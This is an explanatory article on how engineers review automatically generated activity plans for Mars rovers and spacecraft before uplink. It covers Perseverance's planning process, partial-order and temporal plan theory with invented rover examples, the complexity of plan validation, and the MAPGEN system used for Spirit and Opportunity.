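# Human review of automatically generated plans before execution in space missions

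## How spacecraft and rover plans are made, checked and sent

Spacecraft and planetary rovers follow activity plans, which list what the craft should do over a period and the timing and constraints of each activity. Planning software now writes much of the content of these plans. Many missions include plan review, in which engineers and scientists examine the software's output before the craft runs it, then approve, change or reject it.

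A spacecraft's computer cannot read an activity plan, so engineers and their software turn the plan into a command sequence, the low-level instructions that the computer runs. They then uplink the sequence, or send it from Earth by radio. A scientist's request therefore takes several forms before the spacecraft carries it out, and people can check it in any of them.

### Why nobody steers a Mars rover from Earth

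Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to travel one way. NASA says this delay makes "joy-sticking" a rover impossible. The delay varies as the planets move. *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) puts the round trip at between 6 and 44 minutes for Spirit and Opportunity, the twin rovers that landed in 2004.

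Perseverance, which landed in 2021, drives at just over 4.2 centimetres per second, according to *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022). With Mars at its average distance from Earth, if a driver saw a hazard on the screen and immediately sent a stop command, the rover would travel about 63 metres between taking the picture and receiving the command.

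Besides the signal delay, rover teams have few chances to communicate. A rover can receive commands from Earth only while Earth is above its horizon, and it returns most of its data through orbiters. Spirit and Opportunity had about four orbiter passes per sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours 40 minutes), of about fifteen minutes each. Verma and colleagues report that the Perseverance team typically gets at most one chance per sol to uplink commands. Each set of commands must cover everything the rover will do until the next uplink, which can be three sols over a weekend, and nobody can intervene before then.

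### A planning day

The Perseverance team keeps a rough plan for the next three to five sols and starts each day's work from the nearest part of it. The day begins with telemetry, the measurements and images the rover sent back. The Planetary Society's *Practicing Mars 2020 rover operations, on Earth* describes a rehearsal in which about twenty people with assigned roles met at 8:00, confirmed that the rover was healthy, and then had a little over three hours to build a plan.

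Scientists choose targets from the new images while engineers tell them what the rover has the resources to do. They all edit one shared plan in a web program called COCPIT. Deliz, Connell and colleagues explain in *COCPIT* that the program keeps a running total of predicted energy use and data volume and warns the team when constraints conflict. In a typical case, the team needs the photographs that the rover takes after a drive to reach Earth before the next planning day begins, so the rover has to take them before a particular orbiter pass. If someone makes the drive too long for the rover to take them in time, the program shows a warning.

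Once the edits are finished, a user with the right permissions locks the plan so that nobody changes it by accident after the final review. About six hours after planning began, the team reviews the locked plan again at what SpaceDaily's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC* calls the Reconciliation Meeting.

The next step is to write the commands. Traditionally, one master sequence wakes the rover's computer, shuts it down and starts the lower-level sequences at set times. Software fills in many of those from stored sequences and templates. Driving and arm movements depend on the terrain in front of the rover, so specialists write the commands for them with graphical tools. A complex activity can take thousands of lines.

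The team then runs the commands through a simulator, a program that computes what the rover would do and what state it would end up in. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator built around a version of the rover's own flight software, so a command that the real software would refuse should fail on Earth first. The team also checks the commands against the flight rules, the written operating restrictions every plan must obey, such as not moving the arm while driving. Software checks some of these rules and people check the rest.

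Last, engineers review a "radiation sheet" with the exact times for transmission. NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language* explains that the times matter because a large antenna on Earth has to be pointing at Mars when the rover wakes and turns its own antenna towards Earth. The sheet then goes to the mission controller who sends the commands.

According to Barrett and colleagues, Spirit and Opportunity's teams approved their plans over several meetings. They settled the activities at one meeting and approved the master schedule at another, together with its validity reports and a visualisation of the planned movements. At a further meeting they approved the individual sequences. After integration and simulation, people inspected the complete package before uplink. The whole process had to fit into about ten hours.

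Orbiter plans are made much further ahead than rover plans. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, give the example of Cassini, which toured Saturn and its moons. Its team planned the trajectory ten years before the main mission and drafted the commands two years before, then began updating each sequence about twenty weeks before it ran. An orbit is predictable, so a team knows long in advance what the cameras will be able to see. A rover's position depends on whether the previous day's drive slipped in the sand, so its reviewers have hours to check a plan made that day, whereas Cassini's had weeks.

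### What an automated planner does

An automated planner is a program that takes an initial state, a set of goals and a domain model, and produces a plan of activities for reaching the goals from that state. The domain model is a formal description of the available activities, their requirements, their effects and the resources they use.

The rover and numbers in this example are invented. At 11:00 the rover is at rock A with its arm extended, its camera cold and its battery at 70 per cent. The goal is to have photographs of the ground at rock B in memory before an orbiter passes at 15:00. The domain model contains four activities.

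| Activity | Requirement | Effect | Duration | Battery use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stow arm | None | Arm stowed | 20 min | 3% |
| Drive to B | Arm stowed | Rover at B | 60 min | 15% |
| Heat camera | None | Camera warm | 40 min | 6% |
| Photograph ground | Rover at B, camera warm | Images in memory | 15 min | 2% |

There are two flight rules: the arm stays stowed while the wheels turn, and the battery never falls below 40 per cent.

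A planner can search backwards from the goal. To take the photographs, the rover must be at B with a warm camera. To reach B it must drive, and before driving it must stow its arm. One possible plan is to stow the arm at 11:00, start driving at 11:20, switch on the camera heater at 11:40, and take the photographs from 12:20 to 12:35. The four activities use 26 per cent of the battery, which leaves 44 per cent. The heater could just as well come on at 11:20, and some kinds of plan keep such choices open. A partial-order plan fixes the order of two actions only where it matters, and a flexible plan gives ranges for start times.

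Perseverance's domain model is far larger. Its core is the Activity Dictionary, which holds formulas for how long each type of activity takes, how much power and data it involves, and what heating it needs. Deliz and colleagues also separate planning from scheduling, which the toy example combines. They use "planning" to mean deciding which activities to do and under what constraints, and "scheduling" to mean giving each one an exact start time. People still do most of the planning for Perseverance, and software does much of the scheduling, though engineers commonly call that software a planner.

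### On the ground or on board

What a reviewer can do depends heavily on where the planner runs. Perseverance's scheduler, Copilot, runs on the ground. It works out start times, preheating and when the rover's computer sleeps, and the result appears in COCPIT. If people dislike the schedule, they can change a constraint and run Copilot again before the rover acts on the plan.

An onboard planner runs on the spacecraft and makes or changes the plan there, using fresher information than teams on Earth have. Those teams have trouble predicting how long activities will take and how cold the hardware will be, so they overestimate and add margin, according to JPL (NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover). For the invented rover, a cautious team might reserve ninety minutes for the sixty-minute drive. If the drive goes well, a rover on a fixed timetable sits idle for half an hour.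 An onboard planner could start the photographs as soon as the drive ended and the camera was warm.

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that Perseverance's Onboard Planner took control of the rover's schedule in October 2023. The planner makes a new schedule after events such as a wakeup, a failed activity, or an activity that ends earlier or later than expected (JPL, 2025). Before the change, Deliz and colleagues wrote that people would have no opportunity to intervene in the final schedule before the rover executed it. A run on Earth is a good preview because the ground and onboard schedulers share many algorithms, but it starts from predicted battery levels and temperatures instead of the measured values the rover uses.

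### What people review, and what they ask

"A human reviewed the plan" can describe quite different acts, because the person may have looked at any of five things.

Planning starts with the scientists' goals. An error there, such as choosing the wrong rock, can remain even if every later step goes perfectly. Perseverance's team reviews the domain model well before the planning day. The team defines and validates activity types, and daily plans then use an approved version. This saves hours each day, but a wrong number in the model affects every plan that uses it until someone notices the error.

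The activity plan is the easiest of the five to read, since it appears as blocks on a timeline, but the spacecraft does not run it. On Spirit and Opportunity, people added commands by hand for things the planning software did not model, so a reviewer who had approved only the plan had not seen everything that would go to Mars. The command sequence includes these commands but is much harder to read. The simulated result is a prediction, such as a battery curve or an animation of the arm. Looking at it is often the quickest way to spot a bad plan, if the simulation is right.

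When the planner is onboard, attention shifts towards the two ends of this chain. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues propose a process in which the team ranks goals by priority, simulates many ways the onboard software might pursue them, and inspects groups of similar outcomes. If an outcome looks bad, the team adjusts the goals and simulates again. The team finally approves a set of goals, along with a sample of their possible outcomes.

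Reviewers can also ask different questions about the same plan. One is whether it obeys the flight rules. The invented plan does, because the arm is stowed before the wheels turn and the battery ends at 44 per cent. A computer can check any rule that someone has written in a form it can test. Some judgement is still needed, because flight rules have exceptions. Barrett and colleagues report that teams sometimes formally waive a rule, for instance when a spacecraft is already in trouble and the forbidden action is the way to reduce the risk.

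A plan can meet the goal as entered without doing what the scientists meant. Suppose they wanted the photographs to choose tomorrow's route, and so needed to see the ground *ahead* of the rover, but the goal as entered specifies only the ground at rock B. A plan that points the camera back at the rover's own tracks would meet that goal and break no rule, but the photographs would be useless for choosing the route. Software cannot catch this because the word "ahead" is not in anything it received.

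Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who worked on the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers, one of whom said, "We struggle with the science to engineering communication." The interviews suggest that the intent behind a plan takes shape gradually, over many exchanges between scientists and engineers. If so, there may be no complete statement of intent to compare the plan with, and the best check is review by someone who took part in those exchanges.

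A plan can pass every check and still break a limit if the model doesn't match the spacecraft. Suppose the ground between the two rocks is loose sand, and the drive takes 25 per cent of the battery instead of the 15 per cent in the model. The rover ends the day at 34 per cent, below its limit. A simulation built on the same 15 per cent would have missed the error. To catch it, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the model: telemetry from earlier drives, images of the sand, or experience.

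Perseverance's team updates its predictions with the latest measured battery charge and data volumes, but mismatches persist. Hazelrig and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the mission was using three different power models and had not reconciled them. Prediction errors seem to merit the most worry, since a plan can follow every rule and satisfy every scientist but still rely on a wrong number.

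### The European levels of autonomy

European missions have a common vocabulary for how much a spacecraft does by itself. *Space segment operability* (2025), which replaced a 2008 edition, defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out routine operations. It is a standard from ECSS, a body through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations write shared standards. The levels describe onboard functions and do not specify where plan review happens, but this can be inferred fairly directly from the functions.

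| Level | What happens on board | What people can review beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The craft runs mainly under real-time ground control and stores commands only for safety | Each command or short procedure, around the time of sending |
| E2 | The craft runs operations that the ground has planned, from a schedule of stored commands | The full command sequence, which is also what will run |
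| E3 | The craft adapts to events and runs stored control procedures | Each procedure and its trigger, but not which triggers will occur |
| E4 | The craft re-plans its mission in pursuit of goals | Goals, constraints, domain model and simulated outcomes |

Signal delay rules out E1 for routine work on Mars. The traditional master sequence is close to E2, although rover drives have long included conditional steps that belong to E3. Perseverance's Onboard Planner falls between E3 and E4 because it moves activities around and can drop some, but people on Earth still choose the list of activities.

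A mission at E4 could plan on board and still wait for a person to approve the finished plan. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025), which uses a different scale, distinguishes craft that work out a course of action and present it to the ground for approval from craft that carry it out and report afterwards. On Mars, the wait for approval would last at least one round trip of the signal, and usually until the next communication window, by which time the conditions that prompted the new plan may have changed.

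People also keep some control that does not depend on reading plans. ECSS requires that operators on the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually, and that they control recovery from safe mode, the protective state a spacecraft enters after a serious fault.

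## Partial-order plans and what their ordering commitments mean for a reviewer

A partial-order plan leaves the order of some activities open, so it allows many timetables. A reviewer who approves the plan approves all of them, including those nobody has looked at.

Russell and Norvig (2010), in their widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, use air cargo to show why partial-order plans are useful. If workers at one airport load 30 packages onto a plane and workers at another airport load 50 onto a different plane, there is no point in arranging all 80 loadings in a single sequence.

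Putting off decisions about order also helps the planner. *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985) explains why with a classic puzzle about three blocks. Block c sits on block a, block b stands beside them, and the goals are to have a on b and b on c. Putting b on c first leaves a trapped underneath, while putting a on b first means taking a off again to move b. The solution is to clear c off a, put b on c, and then put a on b, which means starting on one goal, achieving the other, and returning to the first. A planner that hasn't yet fixed the order can interleave the steps this way without undoing earlier ones.

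### The parts of the plan

Kvarnström (2018), in *Plan-Space Planning / Partial Order Causal Link Planning*, defines a partial-order plan as three sets:

- a set of actions;
- a set of ordering commitments, each written a ≺ b, which means that action a must finish before action b starts;
- a set of causal links, each written ⟨a, p, b⟩, which means that action a makes condition p true and action b needs it.

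Ghallab, Nau and Traverso's textbook *Automated Planning* adds a fourth set for details that the planner hasn't filled in yet, such as which of two robots will carry a container. That set is empty once the planner has chosen the objects for every action.

Every plan also contains two dummy actions. *Start* has no requirements, and its effects are the facts that hold initially. *Finish* has no effects, and its requirements are the goals. This lets a planner treat a goal like the requirement of any other action.

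An ordering commitment specifies only which of two actions comes first. "Place the arm before measuring" would still allow a rover to place its arm on a rock, lift it off, and then try to measure. A causal link from placing to measuring rules out the lift because it requires the instrument to stay on the rock between the two actions.

A linearization is a complete order of the plan's actions that satisfies every ordering commitment. A partial-order plan is a solution only if, in every linearization, each action's requirements hold when its turn comes and the goals hold at the end.

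Linearizations are sequences, so if a plan states no order between two actions, either may go first, but this doesn't mean they can overlap. Kvarnström points out that the basic formalism doesn't define what happens when a robot does two things at once, and that planning for this requires a richer model. Planning for a rover to transmit while a heater runs therefore requires such a model.

### How a planner builds the plan

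The planner begins with only *start* and *finish* and repeats five steps:

1. Pick a requirement that no causal link supplies yet.
2. Find an action that makes it true, either by reusing one already in the plan or by adding a new one.
3. Record the causal link and order the supplier before the action that needs it.
4. Look for threats. A threat is an action that would undo the condition and that the plan allows to fall between the two ends of the link.
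5. Order each threatening action either before the supplier or after the action that needs the condition.

The planner stops when every requirement has a supplier and no threats remain. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another supplier or the other order. The two moves in step 5 are called "promotion" and "demotion", but teaching materials differ on which is which. *Automated Planning* uses "promotion" for moving the threat earlier, while UMBC's lecture slides *State Spaces & Partial-Order Planning* (2018) use it for moving the threat later.

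Suppose the invented rover starts another day at rock A with its arm stowed and cold. The team wants it to measure the rock with an instrument on the arm, photograph the same rock, send a status report by radio, and end the day at rock B with its arm stowed.

| Action | Requirement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heat arm | None | Arm warm |
| Place arm | Arm warm, rover at A | Instrument on rock, arm no longer stowed |
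| Measure | Instrument on rock | Measurement in memory |
| Stow arm | None | Arm stowed, instrument off rock |
| Drive to B | Arm stowed | Rover at B and no longer at A, instrument off rock |
| Photograph rock | Rover at A | Photograph in memory |
| Radio pass | None | Status report sent |

The planner might begin with the measurement. No step in the plan supplies it yet, so the planner adds *measure*. *Measure* requires the instrument to be on the rock, so the planner adds *place arm*. *Place arm* requires a warm arm, so the planner adds *heat arm*. *Place arm* also requires the rover to be at A, which *start* already supplies.

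The planner next handles the goal of having the arm stowed at the end of the day. The arm starts out stowed, but *place arm* undoes that, so the planner adds *stow arm*. The new action is a threat because stowing lifts the instrument off the rock, and nothing yet prevents it from happening between *place arm* and *measure*. Putting *stow arm* before *place arm* would leave the arm out at the end of the day, so it has to go after *measure*.

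To get the rover to B, the planner adds *drive*, which needs a stowed arm. It reuses *stow arm*, records a second link from it, and commits to stowing before driving. Relying instead on the arm being stowed at the start of the day would have failed, because the planner would have had to postpone *place arm* until after the drive, when the rock would be out of reach.

The rover must be at A to take the photograph, and so far nothing stops the drive from coming first, so the planner orders the photograph before the drive. The radio pass has no preconditions and doesn't undo any condition the other steps depend on, so the planner leaves it unordered.

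In the finished plan, heat, place, measure, stow and drive must happen in that order, the photograph must precede the drive, and the radio pass can go anywhere. This allows 5 × 7 = 35 linearizations, because the photograph can take any of five positions around the four actions before the drive, and the radio pass can take any of seven positions around the other six actions.

A reviewer does not have to inspect each of the 35 orders. *Automated Planning* proves that a plan is a solution if every requirement has a supplier, no threats remain and the commitments contain no loop. The proof removes actions one at a time from the front of the plan. Any action that the plan allows to go first gets all its requirements from *start*, so it can run. Its effects then become part of the initial facts, and since it threatened no link, every remaining requirement still has its supplier. The same reasoning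 applies to the shorter plan, until no actions are left.

### One missing commitment

Suppose the domain model mistakenly omits "arm stowed" as a requirement for driving. The planner still adds *stow arm*, because the team wants the arm stowed by the end of the day. It still puts the measurement before the drive, because driving takes the instrument off the rock. But nothing in the model requires stowing before driving, so the plan contains "measure before drive" in place of "stow before drive".

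The plan now has 63 linearizations, including the 35 from before. In the others, the rover drives before it stows the arm. The photograph has four possible positions before the drive, and the radio pass has seven, so there are 4 × 7 = 28 of these orders. Each breaks the flight rule against driving with the arm out.

A reviewer would probably see one of the 63 as a timeline, such as heat the arm, photograph the rock, place the arm, measure, stow, make the radio pass, then drive. Both the sound plan and the faulty plan allow this timeline, and there is nothing wrong with it. A simulator would run it to the end without error. A program that checks timelines against the flight rules would also pass it, because the arm is stowed when the wheels turn.

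A reviewer who looks at several timelines can still miss the unsafe ones. If software drew timelines at random from the 63, three draws would all be safe about 17 per cent of the time, and five draws about 5 per cent. But schedulers don't usually choose at random. One that always put drives as late as possible would produce a safe timeline every time, so the reviewer could look at a hundred without learning that the plan also allows unsafe ones.

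Examining the commitments works better. A program can establish almost instantly whether any chain of them leads from *stow arm* to *drive*. Such a chain exists in the sound plan but not in the faulty one. For this check to work, the flight rule has to be in the checking program independently of the domain model. A checker that took its rules from the faulty model would accept all 63 orders, because they are all valid under that model.

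A reviewer can also catch the mistake from the causal links. In the sound plan, two links leave *stow arm*, one to *drive* and one to *finish*. The faulty plan has only the link to *finish*, as though the rover stowed its arm only for the night. An engineer who knows the rover might notice this, but would have to spot a missing link rather than a wrong one.

If the rover runs the timeline exactly as people approved it, none of the 28 bad orders will occur. They become a danger when the plan is rearranged after the review, for example by a colleague making room for another activity or by an onboard planner that can reorder activities, as Perseverance's can.

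### Adding time

Ordering commitments can't express limits such as "within ten minutes" or "before the orbiter passes". Planners express these with simple temporal networks, which Dechter, Meiri and Pearl introduced in 1991. A network consists of time points, such as the start or end of an activity, and constraints that set a minimum and maximum time between two of them. An ordering commitment is a constraint with a minimum of zero and no maximum. Flexible plans, which give ranges for start times, are commonly simple temporal networks.

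A network is consistent if at least one set of times satisfies all its constraints. To test this, a program represents the constraints as arrows between time points. "Y comes at most 40 minutes after X" becomes an arrow from X to Y with length 40, and "Y comes at least 20 minutes after X" becomes an arrow from Y to X with length −20. The network is consistent unless the lengths around some loop add up to less than zero, which would imply that a moment comes before itself. Standard shortest-path algorithms find such loops in time proportional to the cube of the number of time points.

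Here is a small example that leaves out the time for placing the arm. The rover starts heating its arm at minute 0, and the heating takes between 20 and 40 minutes, depending on how cold the morning is. The measurement must start after the heating ends, but by minute 35. With *h* for the end of the heating and *m* for the start of the measurement, the constraints are:

- 20 ≤ *h* ≤ 40
- *h* ≤ *m*
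- *m* ≤ 35

The tightest loop runs forward 35 minutes from the start of heating to the measurement, back zero minutes to the end of heating, and back 20 minutes to the start. The sum is 15, which is not negative, so the network is consistent. A reviewer who sees a nominal timeline with heating until minute 30 and the measurement at minute 32 finds three minutes to spare before the 35-minute limit.

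On a cold morning the heating takes 38 minutes, and every start time for the measurement is then either too early or too late. The consistency check missed this because it treats the end of the heating as something the planner can choose, although the team cannot control it. In effect, the check narrowed the heating time to between 20 and 35 minutes.

The reviewer here wants a stricter property, dynamic controllability. A plan is dynamically controllable if the rover can always choose its next start time, knowing only what has happened so far, and still satisfy every constraint, whatever the durations outside its control turn out to be. The heating plan does not have this property. If all heating times from 20 to 40 minutes were equally likely, the rover would miss its deadline on one morning in four. The team could repair the plan by starting the heater five minutes earlier or by moving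 the deadline to minute 40.

Another repair would be to skip the measurement if the heating runs past minute 35, but partial-order plans cannot easily represent a conditional step like this. *Contingent plan structures for spacecraft* notes this limitation, proposes a different structure that can represent such steps, and demonstrates it by sequencing activities on board a spacecraft.

It matters that the rover must choose start times knowing only what has happened so far. Suppose a camera has to begin warming up between five and ten minutes before the arm's heating ends. If the heating takes 20 minutes, the camera should start between minutes 10 and 15. If it takes 40 minutes, the camera should start between minutes 30 and 35. Every possible heating time has a suitable start time for the camera, but at minute 15 the rover can't tell whether the heating will take 20 minutes or 40. A reviewer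 could look at separate timelines for heating times of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 minutes, find every one sound, and approve a plan that the rover can't reliably carry out.

Some plans fail as fixed timetables but work well when the rover can react. If the measurement must start within five minutes after the arm finishes heating, no fixed start time suits both a 20-minute and a 40-minute heating. A rover that starts measuring when the arm is warm will succeed every time, so a reviewer who insisted on exact times would reject a good plan.

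In 2005, Morris and Muscettola published a polynomial-time test for dynamic controllability, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the plan's size. Software can therefore check flexible plans far too large for a person to work through. The result is reliable only if the duration ranges entered are accurate. If the heating can sometimes take 45 minutes, a plan that passed the test for 20 to 40 minutes may still fail.

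The constraints also have to be simple, each with a single range. "The heater runs before the transmission or after it, but not during it" allows two ranges. With choices like that, even the consistency check becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. A rover team faces such a choice whenever two activities would together draw too much power.

### The cost of checking every order

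Listing every linearization of a large plan is impractical. According to the UMBC slides, *N* actions with no order between them have *N*! linearizations, so ten such actions have 3,628,800. Whether a program can check a plan without listing its linearizations depends on how complicated the plan's actions are.

Chapman found a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a given fact is certain to hold at a given point in a partial plan, however someone completes the plan. He built it into a planner called TWEAK. The method works only if each action has a fixed list of requirements and a fixed list of effects, and he acknowledged that actions this simple cannot represent most domains. He also proved that the problem becomes NP-hard once actions can have effects that depend on the situation.

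*On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation* (Nebel and Bäckström, 1994) defines plan validation as deciding whether, in every linearization, each action can run and the goals hold at the end. Validation takes polynomial time if each type of action follows one rule, with the same effects whenever it runs, but it is co-NP-complete if an action can follow different rules in different situations. In the second case, anyone who finds one bad order can quickly show that the plan is wrong, but no known method can confirm in polynomial time, for every plan, that no bad order exists.

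Their example of an action with two rules is a robot recharging its batteries, which fills them if they are almost empty but damages them if they are already full. The effect therefore depends on what the robot did beforehand, and so on the order of its actions. Rover activities can easily behave like this. For example, running a heater straight after another activity has warmed the same hardware has a different effect from running it at dawn.

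For actions with one rule, the test of a single requirement has three parts:

- The condition holds at the start, or an earlier action makes it true.
- No action that could run either before or after the one that needs the condition would undo it.
- If an earlier action undoes the condition, some other action is certain to restore it in between.

In another version of the rover's drive example, "arm stowed" is back in the model but "stow before drive" is missing from the plan, perhaps because somebody deleted it while editing. The first part of the test passes because the arm is stowed at the start of the day. The second part also passes, because only *place arm* unstows the arm and it is ordered before the drive. The third part fails because *place arm* undoes the condition and no action that is certain to come between it and the drive stows the arm again. The program finds this fault without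 listing any of the 63 orders.

The test is reliable only if a program applies it to every requirement in the plan. Nebel and Bäckström showed that working out whether a single fact holds after a given action can be NP-hard, even when the actions are very simple. The difficulty comes from orders in which some actions can't run because their requirements aren't met. If every requirement passes the test, there are no such orders and the difficulty disappears. Nebel and Bäckström thought Chapman had missed a step in his proof, because he assumed that all the actions could run, which is part of what a validator needs to find out. They supplied the missing argument.

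Partial-order plans are harder to check when actions have uncertain outcomes. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* analyzes how hard it is to decide whether such a plan reaches its goal with more than a given probability. Deciding whether it does so in its worst order is co-NP-complete, even in what the paper calls flat domains, where the model lists every possible state.

Counting the orders is a separate problem. Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that counting the linearizations of an arbitrary partial order exactly is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. This is also a worst-case result. The counts of 35 and 63 took only a line of arithmetic because the rover's plan is nearly a chain, and there are fast methods for counting tree-shaped orders and for estimating the number by random sampling. A reviewer seldom needs the exact number,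 because a plan with millions of orders may be safe, while the faulty rover plan has only 63.

The favourable results above also depend on the simplifications of classical planning, in which actions are instantaneous, always have their predicted effects, and are the only things that change the world. Nau (2007) observes in *Current Trends in Automated Planning* that Mars exploration satisfies none of the assumptions of classical planning. Validation can establish that every order works in the domain model, but not that the sand at rock B behaves as the model predicts.

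### Does plan refinement help human reviewers?

Russell and Norvig's third edition reports that partial-order planners generate the operational plans for spacecraft and Mars rovers, and that human operators check the plans before upload. It claims that plan refinement, the step-by-step repair of an incomplete plan, "makes it easier for the humans to understand" what the planning algorithms do and to "verify that they are correct". Here "they" could refer to the algorithms or to the plans. The fourth edition, as reproduced in the study notes *Automated Planning and Scheduling (APS) & AI Planning*, repeats the claim and makes clear that people verify the plans. The passage gives no experiment or citation to support the claim.

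*Automated Planning* likewise says that a partial plan is easy to explain to a user, because the causal links show what each action is for, while a bare sequence leaves the user to work that out. This is also an assertion, but the rover example suggests why it could be true. A timeline of seven actions fixes the order of all 21 pairs, but the sound plan needs only 11 of those orderings. The other ten result only from scheduling, and the timeline does not distinguish them from the ones that matter. A reviewer might want to move the photograph to the end of the day to save power in the morning. The timeline would not show that this would ruin the photograph, but the causal link would show that the photograph needs the rover at A.

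A timeline is much easier to read than a partial-order plan. A partial-order plan has no single state at each moment, since what is true after an action depends on which other actions have already run. A reviewer who wants to know the battery level at noon, or to watch a simulation of the arm, needs one of the plan's possible orderings with times attached. Checking a partial-order plan by imagining its possible orderings would also take far more thought than reading a timeline.

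Kvarnström says that partial-order planning was intended to find plans quickly, not to find partially constrained plans, so any help to reviewers was a by-product. The method also does not seem to be transparent in itself. Before he wrote TWEAK, Chapman tried to copy NOAH, an earlier planner of the same family. After reading its description four times and making three misconceived attempts, he had "a planner that worked, but no idea why". This is only an anecdote, and he was trying to understand an algorithm rather than review a plan, but it does count against the part of the claim about understanding what the algorithms are doing.

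Partial-order planners also lost their speed advantage. Russell and Norvig say that by 2000 planners that search forward from the initial state had overtaken them on fully automated problems, though partial-order planning was still used for tasks such as operations scheduling. This matters less to a reviewer because causal links don't have to come from refinement. The UMBC slides mention that software can compute them from the requirements and effects in the model. A planner of any type could therefore give its reviewers the reasons for each action.

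Those reasons are useless to reviewers who never see them. MAPGEN, the planning program for Spirit and Opportunity, maintained some orderings internally that it did not show its users. We can infer little about what users can understand from how a planner searches unless we also know what it displays.

The textbook's claim seems plausible for understanding a plan, provided that the display shows the links. It is weaker for verification. Software is much better than people at confirming that no permitted order breaks a stated rule, and the results above show when this takes little computation. People are better placed to notice that a reason is wrong or missing, for example when the rover stows its arm only for the night. A sensible display would probably show one timeline for reading and simulation, mark the orderings that the plan depends on, and give the reason for an ordering whenever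 someone tries to change it.

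## Spirit and Opportunity: daily plans built with MAPGEN and approved by people

MAPGEN, the planning program for Spirit and Opportunity, could generate a rover's whole activity plan for the next sol automatically, but the engineers who worked with it rarely used this feature. They had to explain and defend each plan at a meeting before anyone turned it into commands, and they found this difficult with plans that the software had built alone.

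MAPGEN stands for Mixed-initiative Activity Plan GENerator. In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a program build the plan together. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL developed MAPGEN, and both rover teams relied on it after the landings in January 2004. Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues report in *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* that the teams made nearly 2,000 plans with MAPGEN and its companion tools in a little over two years.

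### From requests to approval

During the original mission, the ground team had 19.5 hours to turn one sol's data into the next sol's commands. The ten-hour limit came later, when the teams worked weekday shifts. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes how the team built a plan within the 19.5 hours.

Scientists studied the new data and listed the observations they wanted. The mission encouraged them to ask for more than the rover could do, because at that stage they had only rough estimates of its resources, and a short list might have left some resources unused. An engineer called the Tactical Activity Planner then combined the requests with engineering work, such as testing a heater, and used MAPGEN to fit as much as possible into the sol.

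The approval meeting came next. The tactical planner presented the complete plan, and scientists and mission specialists criticised it. Once they accepted it, perhaps with small changes, engineers could write the command sequences. The mission treated this meeting as a safety gate, so the tactical planner had to "understand, defend, and sign-off on the validity of the plan".

### The parts of MAPGEN

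The mission required the developers to use APGEN, an existing plan editor from JPL, as the user interface. APGEN displayed activities on a timeline and simulated their use of power and other resources. It stored each activity at a fixed time and could not represent relations between activities. It could flag rule violations in a plan but could not help repair them.

EUROPA, a constraint engine from Ames, supplied the missing reasoning. It grew out of the planner in Remote Agent, an experiment NASA flew on Deep Space 1 in 1999. EUROPA usually represents a plan as a simple temporal network. When either EUROPA's or APGEN's copy of the plan changed, MAPGEN updated the other.

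*MAPGEN Planner* (Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, 2003) illustrates the difference between APGEN alone and MAPGEN with a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. In APGEN alone, a user could schedule the picture for 11:00 and would learn of the mistake afterwards. In MAPGEN, a user could not drag the picture past 10:30.

For this to work, EUROPA needed the scientists' requirements for that sol. APGEN had no convenient place to enter them, so the developers added a separate program, the Constraint Editor. A scientist might require that two measurements take place within ten minutes of each other. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of requiring that the drive to a certain big rock end before 13:30.

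The Constraint Editor accepted only strict limits. Scientists could ask for three images of the atmosphere 30 minutes to six hours apart, but they could not ask for them to be as far apart as possible. A plan with the images exactly 30 minutes apart would pass every check in the software, so somebody who knew what the images were for had to notice that it was a poor plan.

### Who or what put a constraint in the plan

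EUROPA's network held constraints from three sources.

| Kind | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model constraint | The domain model | The arm stays still while the rover drives |
| Daily constraint | Scientists and engineers, for that sol | Measurements of how clear the air is must be at least 30 minutes apart |
| Expedient constraint | The program, during its search for a plan | The panorama comes before the spectrometer scan |

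Daily constraints included "pins", which the tactical planner used to fix activities at specific times. The pinned activities were typically engineering ones, such as radio passes.

Expedient constraints exist because a simple temporal network can't store an either-or choice. Suppose a panorama and a spectrometer scan both need to point the rover's mast, so they can't overlap. Either may go first, so the program picks an order and stores it. EUROPA then enforces that order as strictly as it enforces stowing the arm before a drive.

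Reversing the order of the arm and the drive could damage the rover, whereas reversing the panorama and the scan might do no harm. MAPGEN's display did not help reviewers tell the two orderings apart, because it did not draw the expedient constraints.

### How MAPGEN chose the schedule on the screen

MAPGEN's internal plan was flexible, but people saw only one of the schedules the plan allowed. *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (Bresina and Morris, 2006) explains how the program chose that schedule.

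MAPGEN kept a reference schedule, normally the one it had last displayed. After a change to the plan, it checked each start and end time in turn. If the reference time still fell within the permitted range, MAPGEN kept it. Otherwise it took the nearest permitted time, then updated the remaining ranges before going on to the next. Activities moved as little as possible, so the tactical planner could still recognise the plan.

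At the beginning of a session there was no earlier schedule to follow, so MAPGEN made the first reference schedule by solving an easier problem that had the scientists' constraints but no flight rules, and then placing activities close to their nominal start times. This schedule could break flight rules, but that caused no trouble because MAPGEN used it only as a guide to when people wanted activities to happen.

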